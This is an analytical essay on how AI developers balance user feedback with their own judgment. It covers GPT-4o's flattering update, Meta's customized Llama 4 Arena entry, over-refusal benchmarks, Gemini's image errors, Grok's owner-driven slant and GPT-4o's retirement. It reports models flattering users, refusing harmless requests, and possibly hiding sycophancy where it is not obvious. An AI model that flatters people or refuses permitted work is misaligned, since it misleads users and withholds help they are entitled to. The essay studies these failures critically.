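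Sycophancy also has not clearly declined over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it measured gave more considerations in support of the user than against. Sycophancy had risen slightly among models released since 2024, but the increase was not statistically significant. Somewhat reassuringly, even chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic did not polarize participants' choices. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini. The average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for version 2.0 to 1.83 for version 2.5, a small but statistically significant increase, then fell to 1.48 for version 3.0.

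These studies can't establish that user feedback caused the problem, but they show that the industry still hadn't solved it after OpenAI's public embarrassment in 2025.

### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows people two unnamed models' answers to their prompt and has them vote for the better one. Its voters tended to favor agreeable answers. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. By 2025 the ranking greatly influenced the press and the industry, so developers had a strong reason to seek a higher rank.

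Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), its April 5 launch announcement, reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. After people began asking questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In an April 8 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to optimize for human preference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the Arena version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The version developers could download ranked 32nd.

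LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental". But Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the company's benchmark results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

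The damage differed from that at OpenAI. Meta gave developers a different model from the one that had won the votes, so they avoided that model's habits but were misled about what they were getting. Meta's choice also suggests that it did not think the most popular version was the best one to release.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the whole ranking rewarded this kind of behavior. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its models in the Arena. They examined two million contests involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before launching Llama 4. Developers could try many versions, release the one that did best and leave the other scores unpublished.

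This practice can raise a score in two ways, and the argument that followed was mostly about the less important one. The first is luck, since every score contains random error and the highest of many scores is probably too high because of it. Two identical copies of one model, entered for the study, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

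In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answers that a 17-point gap is within the margin of error and that luck disappears as new votes come in. It estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point boost would raise a model's win rate against an equal from 50% to 51.6%. The study's estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena probably has the stronger argument on this point.

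The other way to gain is to find a version whose style voters like. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters really do prefer that style. LMArena argues that any sizable boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, but in doing so it treats popularity with its voters as proof of quality, which Maverick's emoticons give good reason to doubt.

Singh and colleagues also measured what developers can gain by training on Arena data. When they raised its share of a model's training examples from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits for other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI judged this test instead of human voters. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to suit the Arena's prompts, but it is weaker evidence that a model can learn the voters' tastes.

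LMArena said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would help correct a lucky score but not the effect of style on votes. Willison preferred to see the unpublished scores, which would show how well each company was doing overall and make it harder to pick only the best result.

HH was also the winner among several candidates. OpenAI had enough users that chance probably had little effect on the result. But if the candidates differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the most popular one would tend to favor a more flattering model, and testing more versions would have strengthened that tendency.

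### User feedback as a reward and as an alarm

Defenders of user feedback can fairly reply that users caught the fault in HH within days, after OpenAI's evaluations had missed it. OpenAI itself wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. Its testers had also noticed something before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead and then reversed the launch in response to users' complaints.

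However, the company used the two kinds of feedback differently. When a developer uses feedback as a reward, ratings change the model without anyone having to read the answers. An A/B test that decides a launch by adding up users' reactions works in much the same way. A developer can instead use feedback as an alarm, so that a complaint leads someone to read the answer and decide what, if anything, is wrong with it.

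In one widely shared exchange with HH, a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A single exchange isn't evidence about the average user, but anyone could see what was wrong with this one, and OpenAI's staff could compare it with the Model Spec. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users. The others may have gone on enjoying the praise, and if OpenAI had only counted approvals against complaints, HH might have won again. The rollback therefore depended on developer judgment as well as on feedback. Llama 4 was a similar case, because the votes gave it a high score and people who read the published answers could see what had produced that score.

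Developers can tolerate more bias in user feedback when they use it as an alarm than when they use it as a reward. If most users like flattery, a reward based on their feedback can teach the model to flatter, but an alarm can still work as long as some users object and someone at the company listens. An alarm's mistakes also do less harm, since a false alarm takes a few hours of staff time and does not change the model.

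But users can raise an alarm only after a model has reached the public, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The expert testers' doubts were vague, but they came before anyone outside the A/B test had used HH. Users may also never complain about a harmful fault if they enjoy it, so developers have to look for such faults themselves. In March 2025, before HH existed, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, and GPT-4o remained the default until August.

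Training on user complaints can also make them a less reliable warning. If a developer penalizes every answer that users call flattering, the model may keep the flattery that they fail to notice. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in an interview with Goldman that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, published in September 2026, reports that users found recent versions of ChatGPT less relentlessly agreeable than GPT-4o but disagreed about whether it had become less sycophantic. If the flattery has only become subtler, users will complain less but be no better served. A developer would have a better chance of detecting this if it kept some complaints out of training and used them only to check the finished model.

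## Deployed systems where developers' judgment failed users

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it trusted users' reactions over its testers' doubts. Developers have also failed users by trusting their own judgment too much. They have trained models to refuse harmless requests, applied a sensible rule to cases it didn't fit, let an owner's opinions shape answers, and withdrawn a model before they understood why people liked it.

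### Refusing harmless requests

A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". Researchers call this over-refusal and built two early benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, to measure it. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added longer conversations and marked the words that triggered refusals. Of the models tested, DeepSeek-R1 was the least prone to over-refusal but complied most often with unsafe requests, while Qwen2-VL was the most prone to over-refusal and complied least often with unsafe requests. A developer can improve either score just by making its model more or less willing to answer.

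Because most requests are harmless, wrongly refusing even a small share of them can affect many people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 questions about biology come from people who mean harm, and a model refuses 95% of those and 2% of the rest. It refuses 95 dangerous requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes. On a benchmark with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests, only about 2% of its refusals would be mistakes. The developer may still be right to accept these mistakes if one of the 95 dangerous requests could have led to an epidemic.

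That concern has some basis. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on prompts about biological research, cites a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts in their own specialties. It also notes that developers now compete to advertise fewer false refusals, though no shared evidence supports those claims for scientific work.

Safety training can still make over-refusal worse. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared training methods on small reasoning models. One existing method, R2D, taught models to refuse most harmful requests but often greatly increased refusals of harmless ones. Another, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection. The paper's own method struck a better balance but still caused some over-refusal.

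OpenAI tried to avoid this trade-off by training GPT-5 to judge its answers instead of the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why the older approach was brittle. When asked for the electrical details of igniting a fireworks compound from a distance, o3 gave full figures if the request resembled a physics exercise but refused if the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information.

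The new method gives each answer a helpfulness score, h, and a safety score, s, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

reward = h × s

An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Here is how the formula would apply to four answers, with invented scores.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
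| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with a slight violation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Unlike a weighted sum, this formula gives no reward to an answer with a safety score of zero, however helpful it is. But a slight violation can still increase the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful, as in the last row.

Yuan and colleagues compared a new model with a refusal-trained model that differed only in its safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties.

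The method did less for people with harmless requests than these figures suggest. An automatic grader scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, and the gain was more than a point on malicious requests but small on harmless ones. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so much of the larger gain may come from more informative refusals. GPT-5 also withheld the fireworks figures that o3 had given, so a licensed technician would get less help. Five months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI (2026) still listed unnecessary refusals and preachy answers among the problems users wanted it to fix.

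People with bad intentions also dislike being refused, so a developer that treats complaints as a sign of over-refusal has to read the refused requests to see which ones it should have answered.

### A sensible rule without its exceptions

In February 2024 Google enabled its Gemini assistant to create images of people, then switched the feature off within three weeks. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) describes pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to show white people.

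In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave two causes for the failure. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some innocuous prompts that it misread as sensitive.

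This explanation fits both kinds of failure. By this explanation, Google erred in how it applied the rule rather than in the rule's purpose. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Google's staff apparently understood the exception but had not taught it to the model. The post does not explain why nobody caught this before launch, when a few requests for historical scenes would have revealed it. In a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and more testing.

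An A/B test might not have helped much, because average satisfaction could have looked fine if most people asked for pictures of dog walkers and football players. Users exposed the fault by posting individual pictures, and a year later they exposed GPT-4o's flattery by posting individual replies.

### One owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on his social network, X. The company can change Grok's answers within hours by editing its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. xAI said someone had changed the prompt in violation of its policies, and the company then began publishing its prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, a news report from that July.

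Later changes followed complaints from Musk. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that in June an X user criticized Grok for saying that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On another occasion, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WBUR, 2025).

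In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could substantiate. Two months earlier, xAI had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025).

*The New York Times* measured the effect by asking Grok 41 questions from a political survey under the different prompts xAI had used. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This difference is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant. The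 leftward shifts also suggest that an owner who can easily change a model's politics may not be able to do so precisely.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update the previous night had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Under these instructions, Grok was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", match the tone of the post it was answering, and keep its replies engaging. By xAI's account, this led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the conversation. If so, an effort to please users was partly to blame, along with the company's taste for provocation.

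That account may be incomplete. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain the behavior because small prompt changes don't make other companies' models racist.

Musk's views could also reach Grok without an instruction. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts first. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. xAI then told the model to rely on its own analysis.

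A user's complaint had prompted the change in June, so Musk could say that he was responding to feedback. OpenAI also acted on complaints about flattery, but it could check them against its Model Spec. The complaint about Grok concerned an answer backed by research, and Musk's displeasure didn't show that the answer was wrong.

### Removing GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model, especially creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their feedback in designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from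 ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that date and adds that developers could still use the model through the API.

By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates demand among subscribers, because most people use ChatGPT for free and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for those who paid. If 5% of users had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even 0.1% would be 100,000 out of every 100 million daily users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were so unwilling to lose the model that they built their own versions.

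One interpretation is that GPT-4o gave people real benefits that OpenAI's staff had overlooked. OpenAI's decision to change two later models supports this, although a company trying to increase daily use would have had reason to win these users back even if it thought their attachment was unhealthy. The other interpretation is that GPT-4o's flattery produced the attachment. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study trusted a flattering model more and often called it objective, so people might sincerely describe flattery as warmth.

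The fall to 0.1% may reflect both people who moved because GPT-5.2 served them equally well and people who got over a loss, accepted the default or canceled their subscriptions.

OpenAI could have learned more by testing warmth and flattery separately. It could have shown the protesters unlabeled answers that were warm and candid, warm and flattering, cool and candid, or cool and flattering. If they liked both kinds of warm answers equally, OpenAI could have restored the warmth without the flattery. If they rejected warm answers that contained criticism, the flattery would look more important.

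Such a test would still measure only what people liked. To measure benefit, OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o from randomly chosen groups at different times and compared their creative output, mood and contact with friends some months later. A lasting decline would suggest that the model had helped them, while recovery after a few bad weeks would suggest that they had been attached to it but were no worse off without it. The results might well be mixed, since the same person could write a novel with GPT-4o and neglect friends because of it. OpenAI reported no such comparison in its announcement.

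Removing GPT-4o abruptly in August was a mistake under either interpretation. If the model was helping people, they lost that help without time to replace it, and if they were emotionally dependent on it, a sudden loss was especially likely to hurt them. OpenAI had far more data than the print journalists who dismissed their readers' letters, yet it acknowledges that it learned more about how people used GPT-4o day to day after removing and restoring it. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before the final retirement.

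### How often developers guess right

OpenAI's mistake was not unusual for a software company. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, found that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. Amazon commonly tested every new feature, and fewer than half succeeded, so Microsoft's low success rate probably wasn't only the result of teams testing the ideas they were less sure of.

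*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects success rates from several companies and calculates how many apparent successes would be flukes.

| Source | Ideas that help | Apparent successes that are flukes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

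The last column is a problem for anyone who would simply replace judgment with testing. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly help. Typical tests would detect 80 of them. About 2.5% of the other 900, or 22 to 23 ideas, would also look like improvements by chance. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false. The worse a company's staff are at coming up with ideas, the less it can trust a single favorable test and the more it needs to repeat tests that give surprising results.

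Staff are also bad at predicting results. Kohavi's team at Microsoft offered a polo shirt to anyone who could guess the outcomes of six out of eight A/B tests, each with three possible results. More than 200 people entered, and nobody won. The entrants averaged 2.3 correct answers, fewer than the roughly 2.7 expected from random guessing. The team wanted to convince colleagues that their intuition was poor, so it may have picked tests with surprising results.

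Developers can also fail to recognize good ideas. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter on online experiments, describes a proposal to lengthen the headlines of Bing's ads. Nobody thought it was important, so it went untried for more than six months. When a developer tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States.

These figures justify testing any claim that users will like a change. They are weaker evidence about developers' ability to judge what is good for users, since more advertising revenue for Bing does not mean that people found better information. Someone who can't predict which headline will get more clicks may still recognize a flattering or false answer.

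### The charge of paternalism

A developer is paternalistic when it overrides competent adults' wishes because it thinks doing so is good for them. GPT-4o's subscribers could fairly argue that OpenAI did this, since they were paying for a model whose behavior they knew. OpenAI accepts part of the argument. In the same announcement, it promised a version of ChatGPT for people over 18 based on "treating adults like adults", and said it was using age prediction to identify younger users.

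Many restrictions protect people other than the user, so they are not paternalistic. Withholding instructions for an explosive, for example, protects bystanders, whatever the user would prefer.

A developer who restricts an assistant to protect users can best defend the restriction by arguing that honest information helps people make their own decisions. A flattering assistant interferes with those decisions by hiding something users would want to know. The people who described a flattering model as objective had not knowingly chosen flattery, so a candid model would not have overridden an informed choice.

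This defense covers telling users unwelcome facts, but not lecturing them, refusing to share harmless information, or removing a model from people who understand its faults. A developer needs another reason to do those things, such as cost or evidence of serious harm. The hardest case is a model that suits most adults but endangers a few whom the developer can't reliably identify. Protecting those few may require limits on everyone, and the developer should then be able to show that the danger is real and that a milder limit would not be enough.

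### Who authorized developers to decide

Even when a developer has excellent judgment, critics can object that nobody authorized it to decide how an assistant should answer hundreds of millions of people. Grok is a clear example, because one man's displeasure could change what the chatbot told the public about political violence.

Developers can reply that someone has to make these decisions, and that relying on user data would not give them to the public, since a company's staff would still choose how much the data counted. A person who presses thumbs-up is rating one answer and has not agreed to set a policy for everyone else. The data would also overrepresent heavy users and leave out people who are affected by an assistant but never use it.

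The reply shows that user data has no better mandate than developers have, but not that developers have one. Developers can add that people are free to use a competitor, much as readers can drop a newspaper whose editors they never elected. But that freedom protects users less when they can't see what is wrong, and it doesn't protect people who see Grok's replies in public conversations on X without having chosen to consult it.

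A company can earn some authority by publishing its rules, explaining them and letting outsiders check whether it follows them. xAI did some of this by publishing Grok's prompts, but Willison found that the published prompts had never included the line about offending people that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July. He proposed that xAI automatically publish every new prompt when it goes into use, so that the public version would always match the real one.

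## What developers' published rules say about user feedback

xAI published Grok's prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications, in which both companies tell their models not to flatter people. Those are rules about the model's conduct. A rule about the developer's process would instead limit what the company may use as a reward in training, or settle who may stop a launch.

According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow specifications, OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The rule covered the model's behavior, but it didn't stop OpenAI from training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

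### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) illustrates the rule against sycophancy with a user who asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. A reply that only praises the poem breaks the rule. An acceptable reply praises it at some length but also suggests an improvement and mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. On factual questions, the substance of the answer should stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses. OpenAI also rules out white lies. If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the model should not say it is sure she will.

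Each rule has a level of authority, which determines who can override it during a conversation. Here are the levels of some rules related to pleasing users.

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pursue revenue for OpenAI | Root | Nobody |
| Do not undermine the user's ties to other people | Root | Nobody |
| Do not encourage delusions or mania | Root | Nobody |
| Do not be sycophantic | User | A user or a business, by explicit instruction |
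| Do not lie | User | A user or a business, by explicit instruction |
| Defaults for tone and style | Guideline | A user or a business, explicitly or through context |

A "business" here is a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models. OpenAI prefers to put as many rules as it can at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic.

These levels give explicit requests more force than inferred preferences. A model may infer from someone's past conversations that they like a casual tone, but not that they want it to agree with them. They would have to ask for that. OpenAI explains that defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit request keeps the change visible. A reward based on thumbs ratings can cause this kind of drift for every user at once, including people who have never rated an answer.

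The user level has a weakness, though, because the business can give the explicit instruction. A company with a companionship app could tell the model to flatter its customers, who might never know. The rule about ties to other people would still apply, and OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises that personalization will never override a rule above the guideline level, which would protect the rule against sycophancy.

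OpenAI also tells its models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that a user has a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and the general flourishing of humanity. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that anyone who infers wants from behavior must make some assumption of this sort. OpenAI has at least written its assumption down, so people can object to it, and it lets users' instructions override it. The model may push back if a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.

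The rule about ties to other people dates from October 2025. In one example, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them. The model breaks the rule if it agrees that people let you down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". A lonely user might well give that reply a thumbs-up. By placing the rule at root level, OpenAI decided that neither a user's approval nor a request for such a relationship overrides it.

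Later editions extended the rules in the same direction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. In August 2026, it clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification about premises is directly relevant to sycophancy, since a model often flatters people by accepting a premise it should have questioned.

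Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals more directly with engagement. The company doesn't want Claude to flatter people or try to increase their engagement with it or reliance on it. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about them is, someone they return to because it does them good and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, a programmer who only wants working code can rely on Claude to write it, but one who wants to learn needs a different kind of help.

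Anthropic judges reliance roughly by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. This is a better standard than the user's immediate reaction, but it is harder to apply because Claude has to guess, often from a single conversation, what someone would think later. Anthropic also has some models for specialized uses that don't fully fit the constitution.

### Rules for the company

Telling a model not to seek engagement does not prevent its developer from seeking it. Claude could follow its instructions in every conversation while Anthropic chose between two versions of the model by comparing how well each retained users. The same is true of OpenAI's models.

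OpenAI says little about training in its Model Spec, which it calls "an interface, not an implementation." It tries to keep training recipes out because they may change while the intended behavior stays the same. That makes sense for a document about behavior, but it leaves out how much to trust users' reactions, the decision that went wrong in April 2025.

The Model Spec does contain some commitments about OpenAI's own actions. In the October 2025 text, the section "No other objectives" barred the model from pursuing revenue. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the same section as a commitment that the company itself intends to optimize for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

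This commitment comes closest to a rule about what OpenAI may reward. It is a real concession, but "non-beneficial" is open to wide interpretation. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions of the same length can be worth a great deal to users or nothing. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide which kind of session a new version was producing, and the commitment doesn't specify how.

OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A promise limited to intentional compromises would not have covered the system message that accompanied the failed GPT-4o update, because OpenAI says its staff did not intend that message's effects.

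The Model Spec ranks its rules, while training usually weighs them against each other. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described starting from the principles in the Model Spec and using thumbs ratings to teach models how to apply them, which on paper made user feedback subordinate to the specification. But OpenAI's training also combines several weighted reward signals. A root-level rule in the Model Spec prevails however much a user dislikes it, whereas a large enough user reward in a weighted sum can outweigh any other signal, as it did in the business-plan example. OpenAI's method for safe completions behaves more like a ranking because it multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward. A developer could treat candor the same way if it could measure candor well enough.

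After the rollback, OpenAI promised that a model's bad behavior could block its launch. It made that promise in a separate statement about the incident, and the promise is not a rule for the model's conduct either.

### Time spent and return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do. It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. But OpenAI also tracks how many people return each day, week and month, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

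Measuring return visits avoids part of the objection to measuring time spent, because people have to make a fresh decision to come back. But it can also reward an assistant for solving problems slowly, since fewer days of use, like less time in the product, can be a sign of success. The size of this effect depends on the interval measured. Suppose a person has one problem a month, and one version of an assistant solves it in a single visit while another takes three visits on three different days. In a 30-day month, the first version's user is active on 3% of days and the second's on 10%, so a daily measure favors the worse assistant. A monthly measure favors neither, because it counts each person as one returning user.

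Monthly returns are therefore a safer target than daily returns, but they take longer to measure. They also count people who come back because they depend on the assistant, or because it remembers their projects and a competitor's doesn't. The employees who spoke to *The New York Times* recalled that HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, did well on daily returns, the most vulnerable of the three measures.

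OpenAI's top-ranked measure, whether people did what they came for, has neither fault, but it is much harder to collect. The company would have to ask people or infer the answer from their messages, and it doesn't say in the statement which it does.

OpenAI argued that its goals are aligned with its users' because people who get real help will keep subscribing. That argument is strongest for a company that relies on subscriptions. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how people could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. Even if advertising never affected an answer, a user who sees advertisements would bring in more money with each visit, while a subscriber pays the same even after coming back ten times for one problem.

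The statement also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, an idea that OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed months earlier. In the example, a small window asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI could learn something by counting how many people stop, but it should not count clicks on "This was helpful" as praise, because a person who wants to leave after a useless conversation has no other button to press.

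Some of OpenAI's other plans relied on outside experts rather than users or its own staff. The company had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on criteria for judging long conversations, and was setting up an advisory group of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. A psychiatrist can recognize a reply that feeds a delusion even when the user loves it and OpenAI's testers notice nothing wrong. But the single test OpenAI set itself was whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support, which is a matter of developer judgment that usage figures can't settle.

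Seven months later, in March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. Such teasers suit a company that wants people to use its product more, and Daniel Paleka had predicted that selecting for retention would favor follow-up offers of this kind. But the model could also have learned to write them from text on the web or from raters who found them friendly.

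### Where specifications leave a choice open

A developer can use its specification to overrule users' reactions only if the specification settles the case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), researchers from Anthropic and the AI company Thinking Machines looked for cases where it doesn't. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a model to favor one value over another, and gave them to twelve leading models. For example, if a writer shares a first novel and hopes for good news, the model would have to choose between honesty and encouragement.

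The researchers used disagreement between models as a warning sign. Models broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where they disagreed strongly as in ordinary ones. The researchers traced the problem to principles that contradict one another, wording that models can interpret in different ways, and rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one.

The scenarios deliberately set values against each other, so these results can't show how often a specification fails in everyday use. Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things. And the method would miss a bad answer that every model gave, as it would if they all flattered the novelist.

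The problem of coarse rules matters most for user feedback. When two answers both comply with a specification, developers need another way to choose between them, and users' preferences are a reasonable one. OpenAI's haiku example requires a useful criticism but leaves open how warm the reply should be. Users know better than OpenAI's staff how much warmth they enjoy. But a model trained on their ratings could learn to mention the syllable count in half a sentence and surround it with praise. Such a reply would comply with the letter of the rule but still give users the impression the rule was meant to prevent.

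More detailed rules can help, and the researchers recommend that developers find the scenarios where models disagree most and clarify the rules for them. OpenAI clarifies its rules with a few pairs of good and bad replies, usually on hard cases. It also accepts that explicit rules will never cover everything that matters, so its staff will always have to judge some cases without a rule.

### Asking the public about the rules

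OpenAI has invited outsiders to comment on its rules since it published the first edition in 2024. When it issued a major revision in February 2025, it credited outside feedback and its own research, and stressed people's freedom to explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". It later set up a more organized process called collective alignment. The release notes for the September 2025 edition mention several improvements from this process without listing them, alongside clarifications to the sections on safety limits and on honesty and objectivity.

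About 1,000 people took part in OpenAI's pilot studies, far fewer than the hundreds of millions who can press thumbs-up, but they gave a different kind of feedback. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer to their own request. Someone who reviews a model's behavior and proposes a rule has to consider how the assistant should treat other people as well, and can give a reason. Flattery is also less likely to bias their judgment, because they aren't the one being flattered. And a survey can count each participant once, while thumbs data gives more weight to people who use the product and rate its answers often.

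Survey responses have the usual weaknesses of stated preferences. People may recommend candor for everyone else but still enjoy praise for their own poems. If so, the survey responses would conflict with the ratings, and OpenAI would have to decide which to rely on. The survey is a better guide to what the rule should be, because respondents were asked that question, while the ratings better show whether people like an answer that follows the rule.

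A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate majority opinion. If OpenAI had chosen the participants at random, the margin of error would have been about three percentage points. But the sample is far too small to represent the people most at risk. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 1,000 would have about an even chance of including none of them. A developer would have to seek these users out or consult people who treat them.

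Public input also doesn't fully resolve the objection that nobody authorized developers to decide, because OpenAI still chooses which questions to ask and which proposals to adopt. It could strengthen the process by publishing the proposals it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

### What outsiders can check

A published rule helps people tell whether a model's behavior is a mistake or what the developer intended. When HH praised absurd business ideas, users could point to a sentence in the Model Spec that forbade it, and OpenAI could not easily reply that ChatGPT was meant to do this. A model may not follow the Model Spec, however, because OpenAI describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

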